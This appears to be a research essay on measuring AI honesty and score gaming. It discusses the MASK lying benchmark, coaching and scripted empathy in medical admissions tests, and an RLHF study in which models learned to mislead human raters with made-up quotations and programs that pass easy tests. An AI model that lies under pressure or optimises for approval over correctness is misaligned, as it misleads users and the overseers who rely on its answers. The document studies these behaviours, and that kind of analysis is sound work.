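Psychologists have studied this question mostly with people judging other people. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and more than 24,000 judges, who had no training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

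Suppose a rater with those abilities reads 100 answers, of which 10 are lies. The rater would flag about 5 of the lies and 35 of the 90 honest answers. About 12% of the flagged answers would be lies, barely more than the 10% in a random sample.

This baseline applies to chatbots only by analogy. Many of the judges could see or hear the speaker, and Bond and DePaulo found that people judge lies more accurately when they can hear them than when they can only see them. Raters of chatbot answers can do neither, but with time and a search engine they can check facts, which judges in these experiments usually could not do. Checking facts helps raters catch false statements, but it doesn't help them tell a lie from an honest mistake.

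### Comparing a statement with a belief

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) adds the missing information by asking the model about the same fact in two settings. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in March 2025. They keep 500 of its 1,500 examples private so that developers can't train on them. Each example concerns a *proposition*, a factual claim with a known answer, such as "The San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths." The test has three steps.

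1. **Elicit the belief.** The researchers ask a direct question three times, with no instruction beyond telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. For yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions, as a check. If the answers agree, they record them as the model's belief. Otherwise they record that it has none.
2. **Elicit a statement under pressure.** A prompt written by a person gives the model a reason to say something false. It might, for instance, ask for publicity material that would be more exciting if the zoo had mammoths.
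3. **Compare the two.** An AI judge extracts the version of the proposition that each answer asserts, and a program checks whether they match. A mismatch is a lie, and a match is an honest answer. If the model avoids committing itself or has no stable belief, the example goes into a third category.

Comparing the model's belief with the known answer gives a separate accuracy score. In the example, a model that believed the zoo had mammoths and advertised them would be inaccurate but honest.

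The AI judge adds some error. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the final result from their labels matched the automatic one 86.4% of the time.

When Ren and colleagues launched their benchmark, they wrote that no model shown was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, although their full results give Claude 3.7 Sonnet 47.6%. Highly capable models typically had accurate beliefs on over 70% of the examples, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the false statements. One answer is also weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once on 63.0% of the examples, compared with 44.5% in a single run.

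### Is a neutral answer a belief?

The method assumes that the answer a model gives without pressure is the sincere one. Ren and colleagues define a belief by its consistency, and don't claim that models believe things as people do. They argue that a fact a model has learned affects its answers in many contexts. For example, a model that names Paris as the capital of France will also direct a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the French capital. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which makes it more reasonable to speak of their beliefs.

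They also asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answers had been lies, using a follow-up prompt designed to remove the pressure. Its reports matched the benchmark's labels for 83.6% of the answers classed as honest or as lies. This suggests that the labels aren't just noise from the AI judge. It is weaker evidence that they reflect what the model believes, because the follow-up is also a neutral question, and if neutral questions don't elicit a model's beliefs, this one may not either.

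Training also shapes a model's answers to "neutral" prompts. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny that a political massacre took place. The model may deny it in reply to every neutral question and again under pressure. MASK would then record the model as honest but mistaken, even if it used the correct information in other tasks. A pressure prompt that offers new evidence might also change what the model believes, so that an honest answer would be recorded as a lie, but MASK excludes prompts of that kind.

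*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent replication, reports that 274 of the 1,000 public examples state the relevant fact in the prompt, and that the scoring assumes the model believes it, so the researchers don't elicit a belief. These examples avoid the problem of unstable beliefs and resemble the case of the chatbot with the defective product.

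### What the headline score counts

MASK's headline honesty score is one minus the share of lies. Evasive answers and cases where the model has no clear belief therefore raise the score, much as "No comment" counts as truthful in *TruthfulQA*. The launch results in the table show how much this affects scores. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Headline score | Honest share of honest answers and lies |
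|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the best headline score in the table because it rarely held a stable belief that it could contradict. Llama 3.1 405B's headline score is almost as high as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but it gave fewer than half as many honest answers.

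A reader raised this objection in a forum discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* and suggested a revised score that would ignore evasions. The researchers replied that they had calculated a similar score, which excluded examples without a belief but kept evasions. They hadn't made it the main score because it would compare models on different sets of examples. No single score solves the problem, because an evasive reply isn't a lie but isn't an honest answer to a direct question either.

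MASK also misses some deception. It tests for false statements and ignores misleading omissions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that models under pressure often lie about something other than the proposition being tested, and that an AI judge that read the whole reply frequently found lies in replies MASK had labelled honest. According to the paper, this matters less when researchers only want to compare models, since large differences will probably still show.

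### Newer scores

The top headline score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the private examples, is 96.28%. The best score was already 96.13% in September 2025, on an earlier version of the page, Scale AI's *MASK*. Comparing these scores with the 46% from the launch would exaggerate the progress, because the 46% counts only explicitly honest answers. On the headline measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4% at launch. The improvement is still large, since the share of lies fell from about 27% for that model to about 4% for the leader.

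Scale Labs reports that about 25% to 35% of responses fall into the "neither" category, depending on the model. If the leading model falls in that range, it was explicitly honest in roughly 61% to 71% of cases.

Honesty scores reported in 2026 vary widely. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives its coding model a score of about 45%, against 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% when researchers altered its internal activity as it wrote. That paper describes its score as the fraction of honest answers, but 53.6% is close to the model's headline score at launch (55.1%) and far from its share of explicitly honest answers (24.7%).

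xAI changed the test itself. An early coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the company's own limit of 50%, according to a critical commentary, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports 0.67%, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.90%, but both use "MASK-Rectified", which doesn't count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change has a reasonable basis, since a user who asks for a character's lines isn't deceived by them. However, a user who asks for a false press release isn't deceived either, and its readers may be. The rates aren't comparable with the original scores, and they depend on how xAI decides that a role is obvious.

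Scores could have risen for reasons other than greater honesty. The pressure prompts were tested on seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, to find ones that worked. Newer models have an advantage because the prompts weren't chosen to work on them. This selection can't be the main reason for the high rates of lying at launch, because Grok 2 lied most and wasn't among the seven. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post that mostly takes the improvement seriously, raises the possibility that a capable model may recognise a fictional scenario and behave honestly only there. xAI says that it trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and that this reduced deception, which it measured with MASK. Such training could improve honesty generally, or mainly in situations that resemble the test.

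The relationship between honesty and capability has also become less clear. Across the 27 models tested when the benchmark launched, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the headline honesty score fell (−0.60). The fall was weaker once Ren and colleagues excluded examples where the model had no belief, and *The MASK Benchmark*, the forum post announcing the results, claims only that honesty does not improve with scale. The replication preview reports that most of seven newer models fit the old pattern, but two of the most accurate were far more honest than it predicts.

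A high score is more useful if it predicts honesty elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with their success as the impostor in a social deduction game and found no statistically significant relationship. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on MASK but were about average as impostors. With only 12 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The game also requires the impostor to deceive the other players, so success in that role may not indicate dishonesty elsewhere.

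## What do people do when they know their empathy or judgement is being graded?

Medical students examined on empathy and judgement usually know roughly what earns marks. Researchers have filmed and interviewed them, and compared the scores of candidates who prepared in different ways. The findings apply to AI models only by analogy, but they show what can happen to scores when candidates know how examiners award them.

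### Empathy as a line on a checklist

In an OSCE, an examiner usually watches the student with a simulated patient and fills in a checklist. Gormley, Johnston and colleagues (*Scenes, symbols and social roles*, 2020) used ceiling cameras to record 18 encounters in a real end-of-year examination at a British medical school. Six third-year students each spent five minutes with a patient at each of three recorded stations. They had agreed to the filming but didn't know which stations the researchers would use.

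One actor playing a patient told a student that his father had died of a heart attack at 59. The student looked at his notebook, said "OK; sorry to hear that" and asked whether the patient smoked. At another station, the same student asked a patient to rate their pain out of ten, was told nine, and moved on to their general medical history. Students also cleaned their hands with exaggerated gestures and often made eye contact with the examiner before the patient.

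The examiners spent much of their time looking at the checklist, so they heard more of each performance than they saw. An examiner reading the checklist would notice the words of sympathy but could easily miss the glance at the notebook. Hepner and colleagues found that body language tracked raters' empathy scores more closely than a count of acknowledged worries did.

Interviews suggest why students behave this way. For *'I'm sorry to hear that'*, Laughey, Brown and Finn (2020) interviewed 19 students at two British medical schools who were training as physician associates, clinicians who study a shortened medical curriculum. The students said they used "I'm sorry to hear that" to tick a box in an OSCE. One was criticised in a practice examination for showing no empathy in a situation where the student would not have shown any in real life. The researchers call the discomfort of voicing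 sympathy one doesn't feel *empathic dissonance*. Students also worried that patients would notice the pretence.

Medical students gave similar accounts in *Empathy in Medical Education* (Laughey, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021), a study of 13 students and nine tutors. One student said that candidates "drop in a statement" about how hard things must be. A tutor described telling students to avoid stock phrases and find words that felt right to them.

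Simulated patients, the actors who play patients in students' exams, notice the same behaviour. Corrigan, Reid and McKeown (2021) interviewed seven of them for *‘Why didn’t they see my scars?’*. One had played a patient with a fatal diagnosis and remembered a student so upset for her that she thought he might offer to drive her home. She worried that he was losing marks because he wasn't covering the items on the examiner's list. She thought a student who knew little but could bluff and knew which boxes to tick would probably do all right. Two other actors recalled students who responded to the news of a parent's death with "good, good" or "fantastic!" The actor who had heard "good, good" would still advise students to sound confident, even if they didn't know what they were talking about.

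These four studies show that scripted empathy exists, but not how common it is. The participants were volunteers chosen for variety, not to represent all students. Corrigan and colleagues didn't compare marks, so the claim that bluffing outscores real concern is the actors' impression. The studies are also less independent than they look, because two come from the same medical school in Belfast and the other two share a site and several researchers. However, the empathy ratings in Wright and colleagues' OSCE were related to students' performance with real patients in front of different examiners, so scripted phrases had not made the ratings meaningless.

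Whether a scripted phrase counts as proxy gaming also depends on how empathy is defined. One physician associate student watched a clinician comfort a patient who was crying about her cat. The student couldn't identify with the patient and admired the clinician for seeming to understand, until the clinician laughed after she left. He was only pretending if empathy means sharing a feeling, but if it means responding suitably, the patient may have received all she needed. The student who said he was sorry and then asked about smoking did badly by either definition. Students and tutors in both of Laughey's studies preferred heartfelt empathy, but thought that empathy "from the head" could protect clinicians from exhaustion.

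### Three ways coaching can raise a score

*Coaching* is preparation aimed at raising a test score, whether or not it improves what the test is meant to measure. In 1981, the psychologist Samuel Messick distinguished three effects of coaching. *Effects of Organizationally Endorsed Coaching on Performance and Validity* (Stemig, Sackett and Lievens, 2015) uses this distinction to interpret its results. The names and examples in the table were added for illustration.

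| Effect | What happens | Example | Validity of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | The score rises but the skill doesn't | A student memorises a phrase that earns a mark | Falls |
| Familiarity | The score rises to match a skill the candidate already had | A nervous student practises with a timer and stops panicking | Rises |
| Improvement | The skill and the score rise together | A student learns to find out what is worrying a patient | Stays the same |

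Preparing for a test is proxy gaming only when it inflates candidates' scores above their true level. Familiarity with the format makes scores more accurate, because candidates who are anxious or new to the format would otherwise score below that level.

One might expect researchers to detect inflation by checking whether scores still predict later performance, which is called *predictive validity*. A calculation shows why this check is weak. Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r with later performance. Coaching then adds b to the scores of a share p of the candidates and does nothing for their performance. If the coached candidates are otherwise typical, the new correlation is

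r / √(1 + b² × p × (1 − p))

If coaching adds half a standard deviation to half the candidates' scores, the standard deviation of all scores rises by about 3%, and a correlation of 0.30 falls to 0.29. Few studies could detect a change that small. Yet the same coaching would lift an average candidate above about 69% of the uncoached ones. A test can therefore predict almost as well as before and still be unfair to uncoached candidates.

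### What coaching does to judgement scores

Most research on coaching for interpersonal skills concerns *situational judgement tests* (SJTs). These tests describe a situation, such as a distressed patient or a conflict with a colleague, and ask candidates to choose or rate possible responses. Medical schools use them to assess qualities that grades don't capture.

Cullen, Sackett and Lievens (2006), in *Threats to the operational use of situational judgment tests*, developed strategies for two SJTs designed for college admissions and taught those strategies to undergraduates. According to Stemig and colleagues, coached students scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than uncoached ones on one test and 0.22 lower on the other. Evidently, a strategy that suits one scoring key can be useless or harmful with another. The students had little at stake, so the experiment is better evidence about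 the tests than about how hard real applicants would work to beat them.

Cullen and colleagues found that students could raise their scores on the more coachable test by more than a full standard deviation just by avoiding extreme answers. In a simplified example, candidates rate four responses from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), and lose points according to how far each rating is from the experts' average. The experts' averages are 3, 3, 5 and 5. A candidate who answers 1, 1, 7 and 7 has correctly separated the bad responses from the good ones, but is two points out on each. A candidate who answers 4 to everything without reading the question is only one point out on each, and so gets a better score.

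Coaching can also raise scores without exploiting a flaw of this kind. *The use of Situational Judgment Tests in Admission to Higher Education* (Buyse, 2011) cites an earlier laboratory study in which a ten-minute explanation of the dimensions behind the scoring raised SJT scores by 0.34 standard deviations. That is close to telling candidates what is in the rubric. The Association of American Medical Colleges runs an SJT called PREview, and its *PREview® Research* summarises a 2021 study in which coaching with rules and coaching with feedback raised scores about equally. The scores still correlated with other variables, but by the formula above, the stable correlations don't rule out inflation. Candidates also found it easier to learn which responses were ineffective than which were effective.

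### Paid coaching when the result matters

Candidates for medical and dental school in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, sit a government exam that includes a situational judgment test (SJT) about conversations between doctors and patients. Those who fail in July can try again in August. *The effects of coaching on situational judgment tests in high-stakes selection* (Lievens, Buyse and colleagues, 2012) estimated that commercial coaching raised SJT scores by about 0.5 standard deviations. Buyse's doctoral thesis, which gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same research, covers 894 candidates who failed in July and sat the SJT again in August. Of these, 218 paid for coaching in between.

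| | Average score in July | Average score in August | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for coaching | 11.11 | 16.20 | 5.09 |
| Did not pay | 12.52 | 14.74 | 2.22 |

The coached group gained 2.87 points more than the uncoached group, or 0.59 standard deviations. Buyse then compared coached and uncoached candidates who had been about equally likely to seek coaching, based on 46 variables such as their parents' education, their school record and their other preparation. The estimate fell to between 0.50 and 0.53 standard deviations.

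Part of the coached group's gain could be recovery from a bad day in July. Candidates who did unusually badly then had more reason to pay for help, and some would have improved without it. The effect of coaching is 0.30, the August difference, if the group's lower July average was entirely bad luck, and 0.59 if it reflected a lasting weakness. Either figure could still be off if the candidates who paid were more determined to improve.

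In the same examination, the estimated effects of coaching were 0.45 for a test of scientific knowledge and 0.34 for a reasoning test. A situational judgement test (SJT) may be easier to coach because candidates can quickly learn a few general principles for answering well, whereas they have to learn physics topic by topic. Buyse doesn't test this explanation, and calls for research on whether the improvement in SJT scores was genuine.

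### Free sessions, a booklet and private tutors

Stemig and colleagues studied 1,085 people who sat the Belgian examination for the first time in July 2008. The situational judgement test had 30 questions, each asking for the best response to a patient, and a panel of medical experts had agreed on the answers. Candidates reported how they had prepared. The test's developers offered a free booklet of about ten practice questions with answers, and medical schools held free information sessions where candidates could try sample questions.

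| Preparation | Share who used it | Difference in SJT score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Information session (free, official) | 41% | +0.51 |
| Exercises in the booklet (free, official) | 69% | +0.39 |
| Paid websites | 18% | +0.16 |
| Help from friends or family | 40% | +0.12 |
| Free websites | 36% | +0.07 |
| Books | 20% | −0.01 |
| Paid tutor | 8% | −0.19 |

These are differences between people who chose a kind of preparation and people who did not. After the researchers controlled for school performance and parents' education, the difference was 0.46 for the information sessions and 0.37 for the booklet. The difference for tutoring stayed close to −0.19.

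Only 78 candidates had a paid tutor, so the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.42 to slightly above zero. Even the top of that range is far below the 0.5 that Lievens and colleagues found for commercial coaching. Stemig and colleagues suggest that some tutors may have been bad, since anybody could offer the service, and that candidates who have already failed once may pay more attention to their coaching.

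Self-selection could explain much of the conflict. Before any coaching, the candidates in Buyse's thesis who later paid for it scored 0.29 standard deviations below the others. If the first-time candidates who paid were equally far behind, the observed difference would understate the benefit by 0.29, and the real effect would be about 0.45 for paid websites and 0.10 for tutoring. The website figure would match the earlier research, but tutoring would still look weak. Tutoring could have a real effect of 0.5 only if the tutored candidates had started 0.69 behind. First-time candidates had no earlier score to alert them to a weakness, although people who find conversation difficult may already know it.

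The statistical controls give little reassurance on this point. Buyse found that matching candidates on the 46 background variables changed the August difference only from 0.30 to 0.29, while adjusting for the July score nearly doubled it. Parents' education and school marks apparently don't predict who is weak at interpersonal judgement. Stemig and colleagues had no earlier SJT score to use, so their controls could easily have missed the most important difference between candidates.

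The same problem could inflate the estimated benefit of the free sessions. Candidates who attended had slightly better school records and may have been more conscientious in ways the survey didn't measure. The 0.46 is probably an upper estimate.

### Did the skill improve as well?

Stemig and colleagues had later grades for 154 students who passed and went on to take interpersonal skills courses at medical school. If coaching had taught a real skill, coached students might be expected to do better in those courses. Coaching could teach such a skill, according to a theory the researchers draw on, because situational judgement tests partly measure beliefs about which behaviour works, and a short course can change those beliefs even though it can't change someone's personality.

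Only the booklet had a statistically significant relationship with the grades. The researchers doubt that ten practice questions made anyone better with patients, and suggest that candidates who ignore an official booklet may be unreliable in other ways. They conclude that coaching raised scores without improving interpersonal skill.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. After controls, students who had attended an information session got grades 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who had not, just short of statistical significance. The estimate for tutoring was 0.74, also just short of significance, but it is probably based on about a dozen students if tutoring was as common in this group as among all candidates. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether coaching improved the skill.

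Stemig and colleagues also report that coaching didn't reduce how well the SJT predicted grades. SJT scores had a modest correlation of 0.169 with interpersonal grades, or 0.203 after correcting for the narrow range of scores among admitted students. If coaching had inflated some scores, controlling for it should have strengthened the correlation, but the correlation weakened slightly, to 0.153 with all the coaching methods in the model and 0.160 with only the two free official ones.

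With 154 students, however, the plausible range for the original correlation runs from about 0.01 to 0.32. If the information sessions had done nothing except inflate scores by 0.46 for 41% of candidates, the correlation would have fallen by less than 0.01 according to the formula above, and the study was far too small to detect a drop of that size.

If scores rose with no clear gain in skill and no visible loss of validity, that would fit Messick's familiarity effect well, since both free methods mainly showed candidates what the questions looked like. But score inflation would produce almost the same results in a sample this size.

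### Faking on tests of honesty

Some employers use *integrity tests* to judge whether an applicant is likely to steal or break rules. *Overt* tests include direct questions about past theft and attitudes to dishonesty, while others rely on general questions about personality. On an overt test, an applicant who admits stealing will score lower than one who stole but denies it, so the score partly depends on the honesty it is meant to measure. Applicants can usually guess the favourable answer to an overt question, so coaching may add little for the most obvious ones.

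SJTs can have a similar weakness, depending on how the questions are worded. Buyse distinguishes questions about what a candidate *should* do from questions about what the candidate *would* do. Candidates score higher on average on the "should" version. A candidate can answer a "would" question as though it said "should", and the examiner can't tell. The "should" wording removes the reason to lie, because it only requires the candidate to know the best response. But it doesn't test whether someone who knows how to treat a frightened patient will do so on a busy ward.

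A meta-analysis that Buyse cites found that both versions predicted job performance equally well, so the wording affects prediction less than this reasoning suggests. Perhaps most people who know the right response also usually give it, even if a candidate who has rehearsed can know it without usually doing so.

### Who gets the coaching?

If coaching works, candidates who can afford it have an advantage. Test developers sometimes respond by offering free preparation to everyone. In 2014 the College Board, which runs the SAT, a US college entrance exam, acknowledged that costly preparation had made the test less equal and announced free online practice with Khan Academy, an educational non-profit. The Belgian data show how much free preparation can be expected to help. The table gives the correlations between each kind of preparation and candidates' backgrounds.

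| Preparation | Mother's education | Father's education | Financial burden of medical school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid tutor | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| Paid websites | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| Information session (free) | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| Booklet exercises (free) | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Candidates with better-educated parents and fewer money worries were slightly more likely to hire a tutor. They were also more likely to attend the free sessions, to about the same degree. Candidates still have to hear about a free session, travel to it and believe it is worth a day. Stemig and colleagues suggest that highly educated parents may push their children harder to take such opportunities.

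The booklet reached far more people than the sessions did, and its use varied little with candidates' backgrounds. It was associated with a benefit of 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the sessions. If these estimates are roughly right, the test developers did more for equal access by printing sample questions with answers than the medical schools did by inviting candidates to sessions. This comparison is also relevant to whether AI developers should publish their rubrics.

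Unequal attendance adds to the gap between two groups' average scores by the difference in attendance multiplied by the benefit of attending. Suppose 50% of one group and 30% of another attend sessions, and attendees score 0.46 standard deviations higher. If the sessions caused that whole benefit and helped both groups equally, unequal attendance adds 0.20 × 0.46, or about 0.09 standard deviations, to the gap. The difference in attendance in Belgium was probably smaller. A correlation of 0.11 between attendance and mother's education means that candidates two standard deviations apart in their mother's education differed by about 11 percentage points in attendance, which would add only 0.05 standard deviations.

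The average difference between groups can be small even when some individuals differ a lot. If the SJT alone had decided admission and 30% of uncoached candidates had passed, a typical group of candidates who each gained 0.46 would have had a pass rate of about 47%. In the real examination the SJT was only one part of the total, so the effect on admission would have been smaller.

### Casper and its publisher's evidence

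Casper is an online situational judgment test that medical schools in Canada and the United States use to assess applicants. Candidates respond to video and written scenarios in their own words, under time pressure. Companies sell preparation courses for it. In a web page titled *Are situational judgment tests like Casper vulnerable to coaching effects?*, its publisher, Acuity Insights, argues that writing an answer is harder to coach than picking one from a list because it requires deeper thought. It calls coaching effects "extremely small" and says third-party preparation explains only 2% of the variation in scores.

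Coaching can explain only 2% of the variation among all candidates and still give a large benefit to those who received it, if they are few. If half the candidates took a course, 2% corresponds to a difference of about 0.29 standard deviations between coached and uncoached candidates. The difference rises to 0.48 if one in ten took a course, and to 0.66 if one in twenty did. The page also calls an improvement of 0.5 standard deviations found in other research "fairly small", though it would move an average candidate past a fifth of the field.

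The publisher's table contradicts the 2% figure. It covers 16,642 candidates and estimates the separate contribution of seven kinds of preparation. Candidates who took a third-party course scored 0.10 lower than similar candidates who didn't, and the course explained less than 0.1% of the variation after accounting for the other methods. All seven methods together explained 4%. The accompanying text mentions six methods, so it may describe a different analysis. Weaker candidates may have been more likely to buy courses, as in Belgium, so the negative estimate isn't evidence that courses do harm.

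Five other kinds of preparation were each associated with higher scores, with estimates between 0.12 and 0.18: reading the official advice, taking a short practice test, taking a full-length one, studying possible questions and rehearsing with technology. If the scores are in standard deviations, as they appear to be, a candidate who did all five would be expected to score 0.77 higher than one who did none. Motivated candidates probably prepare more and would score higher anyway, so we can't attribute the whole difference to preparation. Even so, the difference is hard to reconcile with the publisher's statement that students can't do very much to improve their scores.

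Acuity Insights has a commercial interest in this question. It sells Casper to admissions offices, which would value the test less if applicants could beat it with a paid course. Its data may still be right, but outside researchers have trouble checking its claims because it sends scores directly to medical schools.

*Bridging the gap* (Shipeolu, Mathieu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a free Casper course for applicants from groups underrepresented in medicine. Three medical students taught 35 applicants for two hours a week over four weeks, with ethics reading, feedback on practice answers and a mock test. On a five-point scale, the applicants' average rating of their familiarity with the test rose from 2.54 to 4.50, and of their confidence from 2.21 to 3.71. They also felt less anxious.

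Messick's familiarity effect would require those changes, but the researchers had no Casper scores to show whether performance changed. Seven of the 34 participants who applied to medical school received an interview from a school that required Casper, but there was no comparison group to show how many would have done so without the course. The programme does show one way to narrow an access gap, because only three of the 27 people who answered the final survey had taken a preparation course before.

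Casper scores differ between ethnic groups. *Evaluating situational judgment test use and diversity in admissions* reports on 1,237 applicants interviewed at a medical school in the southern United States in 2018 and 2019. Black, Native American and Hispanic applicants scored significantly lower than others, though only 20 applicants were Native American. Because the study included only applicants chosen for interview, the differences among everyone who took the test could be larger or smaller.

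Unequal coaching is unlikely to be the main cause of the score differences between racial groups. For SJTs in general, Buyse cites a meta-analysis in which White participants scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than Black participants, 0.29 higher than Asian participants and 0.24 higher than Hispanic participants. If coaching raised scores by 0.5 standard deviations, it could account for the whole 0.38 gap only if the share of candidates who were coached were 76 percentage points higher among White candidates than among Black candidates. A 20-point difference would account for 0.10. Free courses may therefore remove one unfair advantage but leave most of the difference between groups.

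## Does training on human approval teach models to seem right rather than be right?

Coaching can raise a candidate's score without improving the underlying skill. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF similarly raises language models' ratings without making their answers more correct. They used human raters and tasks with known correct answers, so they could tell when a rater approved a wrong answer.

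### The experiment

In the reading task, Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The table shows how the researchers measured what developers want, what raters approve and what training rewards.

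| | Reading | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | The answer that three to five people chose with no time limit | The program passes all the benchmark's tests, 34 on average |
| Human judgement | 35 raters, 3 minutes per answer | 10 raters, 10 minutes per program |
| Training reward | The score from a reward model | The program passes the two easiest tests |

Wen and colleagues ran the reading task with two reward models. The task-specific one predicted the verdicts of people who had judged arguments about such passages. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers.

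There was no large collection of human verdicts on programs, so the researchers simulated the training reward for programming. In a pilot study, raters checked each program by writing about 2.4 simple tests for it, and the researchers designed the reward to imitate this behavior. The reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one rater's verdicts and another's. Whether a program was actually correct correlated with raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

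Most raters in the reading task were teachers, writers, editors or college students, and the programming raters were students of computer science or electronic engineering. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. The researchers removed people who did badly in practice rounds and paid more for correct verdicts, so raters had reason to be careful. But raters in the reading task had three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read.

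| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the number of errors can't explain the increase. After RLHF, raters in the first run did worse than chance. They were wrong 42.9% of the time even before RLHF, which suggests that three minutes was too little for this task.

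The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The last row is based on about 100 questions per run. If each question had one verdict before RLHF and one after, the measured rise from 41.0% to 65.1% could plausibly reflect a true rise of anywhere from about 11 to 37 percentage points. The direction is more certain, because the error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the individual raters in the three runs. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the higher error rates, since programming raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them.

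### What changed in the answers

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After it, the arguments were consistent and their logical errors were harder to see. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and one rater agreed because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

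The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their own simple tests. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the rater wrote, while the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but all of the rater's. The model had never seen that rater's tests, but training had rewarded it for passing easy tests, which are the kind raters write.

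### Rewarding correct answers instead

To test whether the flawed reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had raters judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the flawed reward. Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing therefore depends on what is rewarded, not just on the use of reinforcement learning.

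The comparison is cleaner for programming because the two runs differed only in whether a program had to pass two easy tests or all of them. In the reading task, the control run rewarded the choice of answer and ignored the argument. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure", which the researchers counted as not approving. That run shows that arguments become persuasive when training rewards persuasion. It can't show what would happen if training rewarded a correct answer and a convincing argument together, which is closer to what developers want.

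### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that they had planned to build on the experiment but found serious problems in its code. When they re-ran the reading task with the general reward model and the original code, they reproduced the original result, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained models also chose the same letter on about 98% of the questions.

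The code had cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens. In a check of the shortened passages, GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage. Since the model being trained usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, the main thing training could improve was how the argument sounded.

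Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts, the model learned little, although accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the original decline also depended on the older model or its prompts.

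Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real raters can't check a long text in a short time. This is only partly convincing, because their human raters had the passage and could look up a quotation, while the reward model could not. Wen and colleagues also didn't explain the choice in the paper. An appendix table lists no passage among the reward model's inputs, but it also lists none among the trained model's inputs, even though the code gave that model part of the passage, so a reader could easily miss the difference.

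The replication doesn't settle the question either. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three runs and used no human raters, so they measured how often the model was right but not how convincing its remaining errors were. Accuracy and the persuasiveness of errors could both increase. If accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in their run, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study, raters would approve about 20 wrong answers out of every 100 answers instead of 24. The model would be more useful overall, but its individual mistakes would be harder to catch.

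The re-run did not cover the programming task. That task's code also shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. These flaws are milder than the other task's, so the programming result is now the stronger half of the evidence, though its reward was deliberately designed to imitate the raters' weakness.

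If the scorer can't check an answer, training can produce answers that convince people without being right. The experiment gives little indication of how often ordinary RLHF does this, especially with much larger models or raters who have more time. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that the incentive exists, but they argue that the original setup exaggerated its effect.

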